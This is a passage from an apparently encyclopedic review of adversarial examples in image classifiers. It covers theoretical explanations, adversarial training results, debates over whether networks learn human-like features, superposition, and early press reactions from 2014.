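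One proposed explanation is that a class extending in nearly every dimension of the input space must pass close to any image. In a simplified model with ellipsoids, the expected squared distance from a random point to the class fell from about 500 to about 50 as the class grew from a few dimensions to all 3,072. Among 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional classes were harder to fool, as expected if this explanation is correct.

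It is less clear whether the high participation ratio reflects a cause of the vulnerability or a result of it. Random noise already varies equally in all directions. If a small change is enough to make the classifier confidently label any noise image "cat", the altered images will still cover nearly every dimension, so the vulnerability itself could produce the high ratio. The participation ratio also doesn't distinguish one vast region from many scattered pockets, since both would spread in all directions.

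### A proof for random networks

Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, proved that small adversarial perturbations exist for networks with random weights. "Most" in the title refers to these networks, and because they are untrained, the theorem concerns a change in the output's sign rather than a classification error. The proof requires a fixed number of layers, limits on how much their width grows, and smooth activations, which excludes ordinary rectifiers. Under these conditions, for a typical input x with d values, a single gradient step of length about ‖x‖/√d changes the sign with at least 95% probability. For an input of AlexNet's size, 150,528 values, this is about 1/388 of the image's length, multiplied by a constant that depends on the network.

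The proof has three steps. With high probability, the output is no larger than some constant a, and its gradient at x has length at least C. Within a distance of 2a/C, the gradient changes by at most C/3, so its length stays above 2C/3. Following the gradient downhill for that whole distance therefore lowers a positive output by at least

(2a/C) × (2C/3) = 4a/3,

which is more than enough to make it negative. Daniely and Mehalel use a somewhat more technical argument to show that one straight step also works.

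This proof is close to a rigorous version of the argument Goodfellow and colleagues made in 2014, in which a nearly constant gradient lets many small changes add up. It works because the contributions of an image's pixels largely cancel when the weights are random, leaving an output small enough for those changes to overturn. Training can change both the size of the output and the gradient, so the proof supports the 2014 mechanism but does not establish that linearity is the "primary cause" of adversarial examples in trained networks. For those networks, the linear account is still a good guide to finding adversarial examples, but it does not fully explain why the decision boundary is so close.

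## Training on adversarial examples to reduce ordinary test error

Adversarial training means training a model on adversarial examples made against its current version, usually mixed with ordinary data. Researchers now use it mainly as a defence, but Szegedy and colleagues first proposed it in 2013 as a way to make networks more accurate on ordinary images. Separately trained networks also misclassified some of their adversarial examples, which suggested that the errors were not specific to one network. Training a network to correct these errors might therefore also improve its accuracy on ordinary images. They measured success by clean error, the error rate on unmodified test images, and did not report whether the retrained network was harder to fool.

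### A pool of examples for every layer

Szegedy and colleagues trained a 100-100-10 network on MNIST, mixing a pool of adversarial examples with the original training images. They continually replaced a random part of the pool with new examples made for the current network, so that the network could not just learn a fixed set of altered images.

Szegedy and colleagues found that training on altered images alone did not reduce the error on unaltered test images. The error fell only when they also made adversarial examples for the hidden layers. Each hidden layer of this network turns an image into 100 numbers, and the layers above classify the image from those numbers alone. One can therefore treat the numbers as an input, search for a small change that makes the upper layers misclassify the image, and train those layers to give the right answer. The changed numbers need not correspond to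 any possible image. Szegedy and colleagues kept a separate pool of adversarial examples for each layer and alternated between updating the pools and training the network.

The error on clean test images fell below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% for a network of this size trained with weight decay alone and about 1.3% with carefully applied dropout. On the 10,000 MNIST test digits, that is about 40 fewer mistakes than with weight decay but only about ten fewer than with dropout, and the dropout difference could easily be chance. Szegedy and colleagues called the results preliminary. Their first impression was that examples for the higher layers helped much more than examples for the input, and they planned a systematic comparison.

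### Half clean, half adversarial

The fast gradient sign method needs only one extra forward and backward pass, so Goodfellow and colleagues could make new adversarial examples at every training step in 2014. They replaced the ordinary loss J with

αJ(θ, x, y) + (1 − α)J(θ, x + ε sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)), y),

where α was 0.5, giving the original and altered images equal weight. This was their first guess, and it worked well enough that they tried no other value.

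Logistic regression shows what the second term does. Let the label y be 1 or −1, and let the classifier's score be w·x + b. The product y(w·x + b), called the margin here, is positive when the classifier is right and grows with its confidence. The ordinary loss is

ζ(−y(w·x + b)), where ζ(z) = log(1 + exp(z)).

The most damaging perturbation with a maximum norm of ε is η = −εy sign(w). Since w·sign(w) is the sum of the absolute weights, ‖w‖₁, this perturbation changes the score by −εy‖w‖₁. Multiplying by y gives −ε‖w‖₁ for either label, because y² = 1. The margin therefore falls by ε‖w‖₁, and the loss on the altered image is

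ζ(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b)).

The formula printed in the 2014 paper also multiplies ε‖w‖₁ by y. That is correct for y = 1, but for y = −1 it would reward large weights. *Learning with a Strong Adversary* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2015) correctly places the term outside the multiplication by y.

The result resembles L1 weight decay, which adds λ‖w‖₁ to the loss. The difference is that adversarial training puts the penalty inside ζ, where its effect depends on the margin. Suppose that ε‖w‖₁ and λ‖w‖₁ are both 2:

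| Margin on the original image | Ordinary loss | Increase from the adversarial perturbation | Increase from L1 weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 (wrong) | 3.05 | 1.96 | 2 |
| 3 (right) | 0.05 | 0.26 | 2 |
| 10 (right, very confident) | 0.00005 | 0.0003 | 2 |

When the classifier is right by a wide margin, the adversarial penalty almost disappears, while weight decay keeps shrinking the weights. On images that the classifier gets wrong, the two penalties are nearly equal. Goodfellow and colleagues warned that adversarial training would therefore worsen the fit of a model that already fits its training data poorly.

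L1 weight decay overestimates the damage an attacker can do even more when there are more than two classes. It penalizes the weights of every class as if an attacker could exploit them all at once, but usually no single perturbation lines up with all of them. Maxout networks trained well on adversarial examples with an ε of 0.25. When L1 weight decay was applied to the first layer instead, even a coefficient of 0.0025 was too strong and left the training error above 5%. Smaller coefficients allowed the network to train but did not improve its accuracy.

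### Results with maxout networks

Adversarial training reduced the clean error of a maxout network that already used dropout from 0.94% to 0.84%, only ten fewer misclassified digits. Goodfellow and colleagues then enlarged the network from 240 to 1,600 units per layer. Because the clean validation error had levelled off while the error on adversarial validation images was still changing, they switched to using the adversarial error to decide when to stop training. Four of five training runs ended with a clean error of 0.77% and the fifth with 0.83%, an average of 0.782%.

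The larger network is better evidence that the method improved accuracy. Without adversarial training, it overfitted slightly and had an error of 1.14%, so the new procedure reduced its error by nearly a third. Its average error under the new procedure was the lowest reported for models given no information about how the pixels are arranged, although Goodfellow and colleagues considered it statistically indistinguishable from an earlier result of 0.79%.

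The network also made fewer errors on fast gradient sign examples. At an ε of 0.25, its error rate was 17.9%, compared with 89.4% for a maxout network without adversarial training. Its average confidence on the examples it misclassified was still high, at 81.4%.

Training on images with random noise did not give protection comparable to adversarial training. The error on adversarial examples was 86.2% when Goodfellow and colleagues randomly moved each training pixel up or down by ε, and 90.4% when they drew each change uniformly from between −ε and ε. Random changes often make an image easier to classify, so a network can do well on noisy images without learning to resist perturbations computed to fool it.

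### Pixels or hidden layers

Goodfellow and colleagues could not confirm the 2013 impression that perturbing hidden layers worked best. The 2013 network used sigmoid units, whose outputs stay between 0 and 1. A maxout unit's output has no upper limit, so the network can make its hidden values so large that a perturbation of fixed size has little effect. Rotating the vector of hidden values avoids this problem, but it improved accuracy much less than perturbing the pixels did.

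Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy also expected training with perturbations of the last hidden layer to work poorly. Only a linear layer and a softmax remain above it, and these can't represent a function that stays constant around each training example while separating the classes. Their best results with hidden perturbations never involved perturbing this layer.

Huang and colleagues tried the same comparison on CIFAR-10. A network trained on perturbed images classified 89.0% of the unaltered test images correctly, while one trained on perturbed hidden values classified only 83.2% correctly. They found that a small change to the image became a much larger change in the hidden layer, which made it difficult for the network to be both accurate and robust to changes in that layer. None of these experiments exactly repeated the 2013 procedure, which used a sigmoid network and separate pools. Later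 adversarial training has nonetheless mostly perturbed the input.

### A penalty on each layer's sensitivity

In 2014, Gu and Rigazio tried to make networks harder to fool. They first trained an autoencoder to turn adversarial examples back into the original digits, which reduced a convolutional network's error on existing examples from 100% to 2.6%. But the autoencoder and the classifier together form a new network, which an attacker can also differentiate to find new adversarial examples. Fooling the combination took an average distortion of 0.038, compared with 0.095 for the classifier alone.

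They concluded that the classifier itself had to learn to ignore small changes. Ideally, the loss would penalize the sensitivity of the network's output to its input, but this was expensive to compute. Their "deep contractive network" instead penalizes each layer separately:

J + Σ_j λ_j ‖∂h_j/∂h_{j−1}‖.

Here h_j is the output of layer j, h₀ is the image, and λ_j sets the strength of the penalty. The derivative is a table of how much each of the layer's outputs changes for a small increase in each input, and the norm is the square root of the sum of the table's squared entries.

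The penalty raised the distortion needed to fool the 100-100-10 network from 0.084 to 0.107, but it also raised clean error from 1.8% to 2.3%. The convolutional network's clean error rose by a third, from 0.9% to 1.2%, although the abstract describes the method as having no significant performance penalty. Training with Gaussian noise added to the input and all the hidden layers was much simpler and worked nearly as well. For the 200-200-10 network, the noise raised the distortion from 0.087 to 0.099, while the penalty raised it to 0.102, and both versions had a clean error of 2.0%. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, notes that researchers had introduced many stronger attacks since these tests.

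### Smoothing without labels

Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2015), in *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training*, returned to the original goal of accuracy. The fast gradient sign method needs the correct label to compute the loss. Miyato and colleagues instead looked for the perturbation that changes the network's own prediction most, whether or not the prediction is right. Let p(y|x) be the probabilities that the network gives to the classes for image x. The "virtual adversarial" perturbation r_v is the one that maximizes

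KL[p(y|x) ‖ p(y|x + r)] subject to ‖r‖₂ ≤ ε,

where the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL[p ‖ q] = Σ_y p(y) log(p(y)/q(y)) measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. Training then minimizes

average of −log p(y|x) + λ × average of KL[p(y|x) ‖ p(y|x + r_v)].

The first average needs labelled images, but the second can include any image.

The gradient at the original image can't be used to find the perturbation r_v, because the divergence is zero at r = 0 and never negative, which makes its gradient there zero. Miyato and colleagues therefore take a tiny step in a random direction, compute the gradient at that point, and scale it to length ε. Repeating this brings r_v closer to the direction of greatest curvature, but a single iteration was enough in their experiments. Each training update needs at most three forward and backward passes.

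They compared several methods on MNIST, averaging the clean error over ten runs:

| Training method | Clean error |
|---|---|
| No added perturbations | 1.11% |
| Random perturbations | 0.843% |
| Adversarial training, maximum norm | 0.788% |
| Adversarial training, L2 norm | 0.708% |
| Virtual adversarial training | 0.637% |

The result in the third row is close to the 0.782% that Goodfellow and colleagues got with a different kind of network, so the improvement is more likely to be real. But random perturbations alone gave more than half the improvement of virtual adversarial training. Random noise had been nearly useless against attack in 2014, so a method can improve accuracy without giving much protection.

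Virtual adversarial training helped most when few images had labels. With labels for only 100 training digits, it had an error of 2.33%, compared with 21.98% for a network trained on the labelled digits alone. Miyato and colleagues used another 1,000 labelled digits to choose ε, so the method needed more than 100 labels. On a set of photographed house numbers with 1,000 labelled images, the error fell from 43.21% to 24.63%. *Virtual Adversarial Training* (Miyato, Maeda and colleagues, 2017) described an improved version, which achieved the best results then known for learning from partly labelled data on the house numbers and CIFAR-10.

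### Training for the worst case

In November 2015, Huang and colleagues and Shaham, Yamada and Negahban (2015), in *Understanding Adversarial Training*, proposed essentially the same objective:

min_θ Σ_i max_{‖r_i‖ ≤ c} J(θ, x_i + r_i, y_i).

For each training image x_i, the inner part finds the perturbation of size at most c that gives the highest loss. The outer part finds the weights that minimize the sum of these worst losses. Goodfellow and colleagues had already described adversarial training as reducing the worst-case error. Shaham and colleagues connected it to robust optimization, an older field concerned with solutions that still work well when the data are slightly wrong.

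This objective has no separate term for the original images and doesn't strictly need one. Because r_i = 0 is always allowed, the worst-case loss can never be lower than the ordinary loss. Neither group could solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so both used a single gradient step to approximate r_i, then held it fixed while updating the weights. Huang and colleagues proved that holding r_i fixed gives the correct gradient almost everywhere under mild conditions, but only if r_i is the worst perturbation. Shaham and colleagues expected training to take about twice as long as usual.

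The table compares networks with and without worst-case training. Huang and colleagues made new adversarial examples for each network, with L2 distances of 1.5 on MNIST and 0.5 on CIFAR-10. The rows for Shaham and colleagues use adversarial examples that had fooled the original network, which is an easier test for the retrained network.

| Experiment | Clean error, before | Clean error, after | Adversarial error, before | Adversarial error, after |
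|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, MNIST | 0.78% | 0.66% | 51.1% | 3.7% |
| Huang and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 11.9% | 13.6% | 53.4% | 25.0% |
| Shaham and colleagues, MNIST | 0.91% | 0.67% | 100% | 20.0% |
| Shaham and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 9.21% | 8.64% | 100% | 35.0% |

Both groups reduced error on clean MNIST images, but they got opposite results on CIFAR-10. All the networks in the rows for Huang and colleagues used dropout. When Huang and colleagues also added batch normalization, which rescales the values inside the network during training, the loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10 shrank to half a percentage point. It wasn't yet clear that making a network more robust reduced its accuracy on clean images.

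### Robustness to a single step

Early tests of robustness mostly used the same kind of one-step attack as the training, which made the networks look safer than they were. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016), Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio applied adversarial training to ImageNet and found that it protected a network against one-step attacks. Attacks that take several smaller steps, recomputing the gradient each time, are a harder test.

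*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) traces the problem to the training objective. A network can reduce its loss on one-step examples by becoming stable around each image, or by curving its loss surface so that the gradient at the image points in a harmless direction. In the second case, the network correctly classifies the image that one step produces, but a perturbation of the same size in another direction still causes an error. The paper proposed also training on examples made on other networks, whose gradients the training doesn't affect.

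The 2014 results may have contained a sign of this. Adversarial examples made on the original maxout network fooled the adversarially trained network 19.6% of the time, while those made on the adversarially trained network itself fooled it 17.9% of the time, even though an attacker with full access to a network should normally do better than one working from a substitute.

Kurakin and colleagues found another flaw, which they called label leaking. Some of their networks did better on adversarial examples than on the original images. The one-step attack uses the correct label to choose the perturbation, so the perturbation can reveal the label. In logistic regression, for example, the attack adds a pattern to images of one class and subtracts it from images of the other. A more flexible model could learn to infer the label from whether the pattern was added or subtracted.

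The more lasting solution was to train on stronger attacks. In 2017, Aleksander Madry and colleagues trained MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks on examples from projected gradient descent, the kind of repeated search that Biggio and colleagues had used in 2013. This takes a lot of computation because each step of the attack requires another backward pass through the network. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) describes extending the method to ImageNet with 53 machines, each with its own graphics processor.

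One-step tests are still misleading. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) lists one recent adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network as having 60.44% accuracy under the one-step fast gradient sign method but 48.10% under AutoAttack, a standard combination of four stronger attacks.

### The cost in accuracy

With stronger attacks and harder datasets, adversarial training usually makes a network less accurate on ordinary images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 184 networks from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of models built to resist attack, with ordinarily trained networks of the same or a similar design, using published accuracies for the latter. Among networks built to resist attacks limited in maximum norm, accuracy on unaltered images was lower by an average of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 points on ImageNet. The average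 gap was 17.5 points on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes.

These gaps are approximate. About half of the comparisons used a related design because no published figure existed for the exact one, and the ordinary networks may have had different training recipes. Counting only exact matches reduces the CIFAR-100 gap to 14.0 points but leaves the CIFAR-10 gap at 7.9. The ImageNet comparisons were all exact matches.

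The 2014 analysis of logistic regression may partly explain the change since the MNIST experiments. A network can classify almost every MNIST digit by a wide margin, so the adversarial penalty mostly disappears, and what remains helps to prevent overfitting. Photographs are harder to classify, so more of them lie close to a boundary, where the penalty stays large and can worsen the fit. The explanation is incomplete because the analysis covers a linear model and deep networks can also overfit photographs.

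Two of the 184 networks, however, were more accurate than their ordinary counterparts, each by about 0.4 points. AdvProp, a method that researchers at Google and Johns Hopkins University introduced in 2019, used adversarial examples to make ImageNet classifiers more accurate, which had been the 2013 paper's aim on MNIST. It normalizes original and adversarial images separately during training, so that the statistics of one don't affect the other.

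Bunzel's figures, from July 2026, include the most robust network on each part of the leaderboard. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a network classifies correctly, and robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly after AutoAttack alters them.

| Dataset and limit on the perturbation | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Best clean accuracy of any ordinary network |
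|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8 grey levels per pixel value | 93.6% | 75.28% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 distance of 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-100, 8 grey levels per pixel value | 75.13% | 44.78% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet, 4 grey levels per pixel value | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.00% |

All four networks date from 2024, as do the newest entries on the leaderboard. Smaller networks do considerably worse. *Robust Alignment* (2026) lists an 18-layer network, trained with a method from 2020, with 81.11% clean accuracy and 50.09% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Salvatore and colleagues point out that robust accuracy measured this way is only an upper bound.

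## What the results were taken to say about learned features

Half of "Intriguing properties of neural networks" is about adversarial examples. The other half, which people often forget, is about what single hidden units represent. Researchers had been interpreting a unit by collecting the images that activate it most and asking what they have in common. Szegedy and colleagues found that the images that most activate a random combination of units seemed to have just as much in common. Both halves raised doubts about whether networks learn anything like the concepts people use to tell objects apart.

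### Single units and random directions

Let φ(x) be the list of activations in one layer of a network when its input is the image x. To see what unit i responds to, one looks for the image

x′ = argmax_{x ∈ I} ⟨φ(x), e_i⟩,

where I is a set of images that the network was not trained on, and e_i is a list with a 1 in position i and 0 everywhere else. The angle brackets stand for the dot product, which here just picks out the activation of unit i. Szegedy and colleagues compared this with

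x′ = argmax_{x ∈ I} ⟨φ(x), v⟩,

where v is a random direction, which gives every unit in the layer its own random weight. If a layer has three units with activations 2, 0 and 5, the first formula gives the image a score of 5 for the third unit. With v = (0.5, −0.7, 0.5), the second formula gives it 3.5.

Szegedy and colleagues displayed several of the images that scored highest on single units and on random directions in a layer's activations. They did this for a convolutional network trained on MNIST, using the test digits, and for AlexNet, using validation photographs. One MNIST unit seemed to respond to a straight diagonal stroke, and one random direction to a straight upper stroke or a round lower one. The groups of photographs also looked meaningful for both units and random directions. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that single units are no better than random directions for inspecting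 what a layer represents.

The evidence was a set of pictures and captions, with no control group. In *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers*, Shalizi objected that people are very good at finding themes in random collections. He cited an experiment in which people shown random lists of words came up with themes such as "related to motel service". He asked how much meaning people would find in an equally large set of images picked at random. Without that comparison, the themes might reflect the viewers more than the network. The objection applies equally to the older practice of interpreting single units. Shalizi thought that the 2013 finding, if right, supported an idea from earlier neural-network research, that a concept such as "white flower" is spread across many units rather than having its own.

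In *Network Dissection* (2017), Bau, Zhou and colleagues measured which concepts each unit detected instead of relying on a viewer's impression. They used photographs in which people had marked the regions showing each of 1,197 concepts, such as lamps, legs and colours. For each unit, they found the regions where its activation was in the top 0.5% and compared them with the marked regions. They counted the unit as a detector for a concept if the overlap was more than 4% of the area the two sets of regions covered together. They then applied a random rotation to the 256 units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, so that each new value was a weighted sum of all the old ones. The rotated layer had detectors for 80% fewer distinct concepts than the original.

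This contradicts the 2013 conclusion, at least for that layer of an AlexNet trained to recognize scenes. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) found that rotation also reduced the number of interpretable units in ResNet-50. The rotation loses no information, because the next layer could reverse it, leaving the network's accuracy unchanged. So a network doesn't need interpretable units to classify well. Bau and colleagues' count also misses any concept that nobody had marked in the photographs, so the rotated layer may have had regularities it could not detect.

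Both formulas pick out only real images, so they can show what those images have in common within a layer but not how the layer responds to anything else. Szegedy and colleagues therefore searched for adversarial examples in the space immediately around each image, and found that the network behaved much more strangely there than the rows of pictures suggested.

### The Potemkin village

In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues concluded from these failures that classifiers with excellent test results were not learning the true concepts that determine the correct label. They called what the classifiers had learned a "Potemkin village", a false front that works on naturally occurring data but is exposed as a fake by inputs that are unlikely to occur in that data.

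A popular technique in computer vision measures how different two images look by the distance between their network activations. Krizhevsky and colleagues had used this distance with AlexNet to find photographs of similar objects. Goodfellow and colleagues found the implications for this technique particularly disappointing. They argued that the distance can't track perceived similarity if two images that look the same belong to completely different classes in the network's representation.

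A changed label does not quite prove this, because an image whose activations lie close to a class boundary can change label while its activations hardly move. The distance between the activations of the original and altered images would then still be small, as it should be for two images that look alike.

Two other papers from December 2014 were relevant to the same question. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) produced images that people could not recognize, some resembling static, which networks labelled as familiar objects with 99.99% confidence. In *Visual Causal Feature Learning*, Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2014) defined the visual cause of a behaviour, distinguishing it from features that merely correlate with the behaviour, and trained a system to find that cause by manipulating images.

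### Imitating another image's activations

Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2015), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, supplied the missing evidence about distance. They took a source image I_s and an unrelated guide image I_g, and looked for a slightly altered version of the source whose activations matched those of the guide. If φ_k(I) is the list of activations in layer k, the task is to

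minimize ‖φ_k(I) − φ_k(I_g)‖₂² subject to ‖I − I_s‖_∞ < δ.

The search used box-constrained L-BFGS, usually with δ set to 10 of the 255 grey levels, and did not use class labels.

Most of the experiments used the 4,096-unit last hidden layer of CaffeNet, a network very similar to AlexNet. In 100 random pairs of ImageNet photographs, the altered image never kept the source's label and received the guide's 95% of the time. At this δ, the search typically cut the distance between the source's and the guide's activations to about 12% of its original value. In 71% of pairs, the altered image and the guide had exactly the same three nearest neighbours among the training images of the guide's class. By statistical tests of the surrounding activations, the altered image was also a typical member of the guide's neighbourhood.

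The 2013 attack gives a different result. When Sabour and colleagues used it to produce a chosen label, the adversarial images' activations were not typical of the images around them. *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples* (2017) measured activations in the last convolutional layer and found that many such images had still moved away from their original class, and that the great majority were close to the target class.

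Activation distance fails by a wide margin as a measure of perceived similarity, since a picture of a car can have almost the same activations as a picture of a dog. Sabour and colleagues called the changes imperceptible, but that is doubtful at 10 grey levels because most of Redgrave and Czajka's viewers noticed changes of 8. Still, the altered images showed no visible trace of the guide image, so a person who noticed the change would still see a car.

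The linearity hypothesis does not easily explain this result. Sabour and colleagues replaced the network with its linear approximation at the source image and repeated the search. This never reduced the distance to the guide below 80% of its original value, whereas the search on the real network at least halved the distance for most layers once δ was large enough.

Another experiment by Sabour and colleagues makes the Potemkin reading harder to defend. When they gave CaffeNet random orthonormal weights, they could imitate a guide's activations almost as closely as in the trained network. An untrained network has learned no concepts, so this weakness can't come entirely from learning the wrong ones. They suggested that the network's structure may be a significant factor. The method did not always work on handwritten characters or low-resolution images, where they sometimes had to allow changes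 so large that the guide became visible.

### Patterns that predict the label but look like noise

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues proposed almost the opposite of the Potemkin reading in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). In their account, networks learn patterns that do predict the label on new images, but some of these patterns are invisible to people and easy to reverse with a small perturbation.

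They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes labelled y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if

average of y·f(x) ≥ ρ

for some ρ > 0, so that it tends to have the same sign as the label. It is robustly useful if, for some γ > 0,

average of min_δ y·f(x + δ) ≥ γ,

where the minimum is over all permitted perturbations δ. A useful feature that fails the second condition is "non-robust". Training to reduce the ordinary loss rewards both kinds of feature equally.

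The main experiment tests whether the perturbations contain such features. Researchers perturb each training image slightly until an ordinary network assigns it to a wrong class, then label the image with that class. For example, they label a photograph of a dog "cat" once the network classifies it as a cat. To a person, all the labels look wrong. The researchers then train a new network on these images alone and test it on unaltered images with their correct labels. If the perturbations merely exploited quirks of the first network, the new one should learn nothing useful.

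Ilyas and colleagues chose the wrong labels in two ways. In one version, they picked each label at random, so the visible content of an image was almost no help in predicting its label. In the other, they gave every class a fixed replacement label, such as "cat" for all dogs. The second version is a harder test because a network that learned from the visible dogs would label real dogs as cats.

| Training set | Accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images | Accuracy on unaltered Restricted ImageNet images |
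|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, fixed replacement labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Restricted ImageNet groups some of ImageNet's classes into a few broad ones. Random guessing on CIFAR-10 would score 10%, so the network learned a good deal about real images even from the harder version.

In a companion experiment, Ilyas and colleagues used nearly the same search as Sabour and colleagues, but without a limit on the change. They altered an unrelated photograph until its activations matched those of a training image, and gave it that image's label. When the activations came from an ordinary network, the altered photographs still looked more like the starting photographs than the training images, and a network trained on them was accurate but had almost no robustness. When the activations came from an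 adversarially trained network, ordinary training on the altered photographs produced a network with considerable robustness, so changing the data alone was enough to make a network harder to fool.

This account also offers an explanation for why adversarial examples transfer between networks trained on different images, the result that had most surprised Szegedy and colleagues. If the fragile patterns are in the data, two networks trained on separate samples will tend to learn the same ones. Ilyas and colleagues used a ResNet-50 to make the perturbations in the set with fixed replacement labels, then trained five network designs on that set. The designs that learned most from it were also fooled most often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples.

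### Replies to the features account

In August 2019, the online journal Distill published six comments on the paper. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that two of the commentators, Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, were sceptical at first but independently reproduced the relabelling result. Most of the disagreement was about what the result meant.

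Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, suspected that the perturbations might contain faint traces of robust features. He trained a linear classifier on the perturbed CIFAR-10 images using only provably robust features. With random labels, it scored 23.5% on ordinary test images, so some of the original 63.3% accuracy may come from robust features. (Goh compares his figure with 88%, which is the result for Restricted ImageNet.) With fixed replacement labels, it scored 6.81%, which is below chance, as expected if the robust features point to the wrong class. The 43.7% accuracy with fixed labels, though lower, is therefore better evidence for non-robust features.

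Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, trained a network on unperturbed images whose labels were all another model's mistakes, and it still generalized to the original test set. He saw the relabelling experiment as a special case of learning from a model's errors. In their reply, *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) gave the example of a model that associates green backgrounds with frogs and so calls a horse on grass a frog. A second model trained on that label learns the same association, which helps it recognize real frogs. They argued that this is the process they had described. Wallace's result does mean, though, that learning from wrong labels is not by itself a sign of anything peculiar to adversarial perturbations.

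The most direct challenge came from *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019). Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that did not transfer to other networks, and training on them taught a new network nothing useful about real images. He also showed that adversarial examples can arise when the data contain no non-robust features, for instance because of overfitting or wrong labels in the training set. Ilyas and his co-authors accepted this and said they had never meant to claim that all adversarial examples come from useful features, only that fixing a model's bugs would not be enough to eliminate adversarial examples. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) keeps the distinction between features and bugs, and calls examples that exploit blind spots in one particular set of weights "adversarial bugs".

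The relabelling result is strong evidence that standard attacks change patterns with real predictive value, but it doesn't show how much of a network's vulnerability comes from those patterns. It also doesn't restore the idea that networks learn the concepts people have in mind, since a pattern can predict the label "cat" throughout a dataset and still have nothing to do with what makes an animal a cat.

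### More features than units

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, look for the cause of adversarial examples in how a network stores its features. They assume that each feature corresponds to a direction in a layer's activations. A layer with n units has room for only n directions at right angles. But if most features are absent from most images, the layer can represent many more than n features by letting their directions overlap slightly. This is called superposition. Elhage and colleagues had suggested in 2022 that it might be linked to adversarial examples.

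Features whose directions overlap interfere with each other. If feature i has activation a_i and direction f_i, it adds a_i⟨f_i, f_j⟩ to the apparent activation of feature j. On ordinary images few features are active, and the network can learn to ignore the small errors, but an attacker can activate many overlapping features at once. Suppose that 50 features each overlap with "dog" by 0.1 and the attacker raises each activation by 0.1. Each feature then adds 0.01 to the apparent activation of "dog", for a total of 0.5. The linearity hypothesis relies on the same arithmetic, with pixels instead of overlapping features.

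Superposition would also connect the 2013 paper's two findings. A layer with more features than units can't give each feature its own unit, which would explain both why single units are often hard to interpret and why the network is easy to fool. Gorton and Lewis note that adversarially trained networks tend to have units that match human concepts more closely, as this account would predict.

They tested the idea on small networks that compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them:

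h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

Here x is the list of features, W holds their directions, b is a list of constants, and ReLU is the rectifier. The experiment covered 30 networks, with the probability that a feature is present ranging from 1 down to 0.1. As features became rarer, the networks packed more of them into each dimension, and perturbations of 10% of the input's length did more damage, except that vulnerability dipped when features shared dimensions in opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced the number of features per dimension. The resulting networks were often more robust than expected from their remaining superposition, so robustness must depend on how the features overlap as well as how much.

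Nobody can set or directly measure superposition in a real image classifier. Gorton and Lewis looked for indirect evidence in ResNet18, an 18-layer convolutional network trained on ImageNet. They used a sparse autoencoder, which is trained to reconstruct a layer's activations from a large set of features with only a few active at a time. Its reconstructions were better for adversarially trained versions of the network, and better still for those trained against larger perturbations. They take this as a sign of less superposition and say they can't think of another explanation. But adversarial training might instead concentrate the activations in fewer directions, which could make them easier to reconstruct even if the features overlapped just as much.

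They also counted active features. In the last group of layers, the average rose from 126 on unaltered images to 351 under an attack with repeated steps, as it should if attacks work by activating many interfering features. Under the fast gradient sign method, it rose only to 128. (In September 2025 they corrected a plotting error that had exaggerated these differences.)

The ResNet18 results suggest that making a network robust reduces superposition, but not that reducing superposition would make it robust. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they can't say how much of the vulnerability superposition explains. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025), which studied toy models and vision transformers, concludes that superposition is sufficient to make a network vulnerable but has not been shown to be necessary. An attack exploits whichever weakness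 requires the smallest perturbation, and in a network with spare capacity, that may be something other than superposition.

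## How researchers and the press received the findings, 2014 to 2016

"Intriguing properties of neural networks" presents its findings as a curiosity. In the abstract, Szegedy and colleagues wrote that deep networks learn solutions that could have "counter-intuitive properties". They did not describe an attacker or any harm. Journalists and bloggers soon took the result for a flaw in deep learning, and by 2017 many researchers treated it as a security problem.

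### First reactions in 2014

The story reached Slashdot, a technology news site, in late May 2014. In *The Flaw Lurking In Every Deep Neural Net*, mikejuk called the existence of these blind spots "frankly astonishing" and asked what would happen if a self-driving car mistook a pedestrian for clear road. On 27 May, the programming website I Programmer called the result perhaps the biggest news about neural networks since backpropagation and warned against using such networks where safety depended on them.

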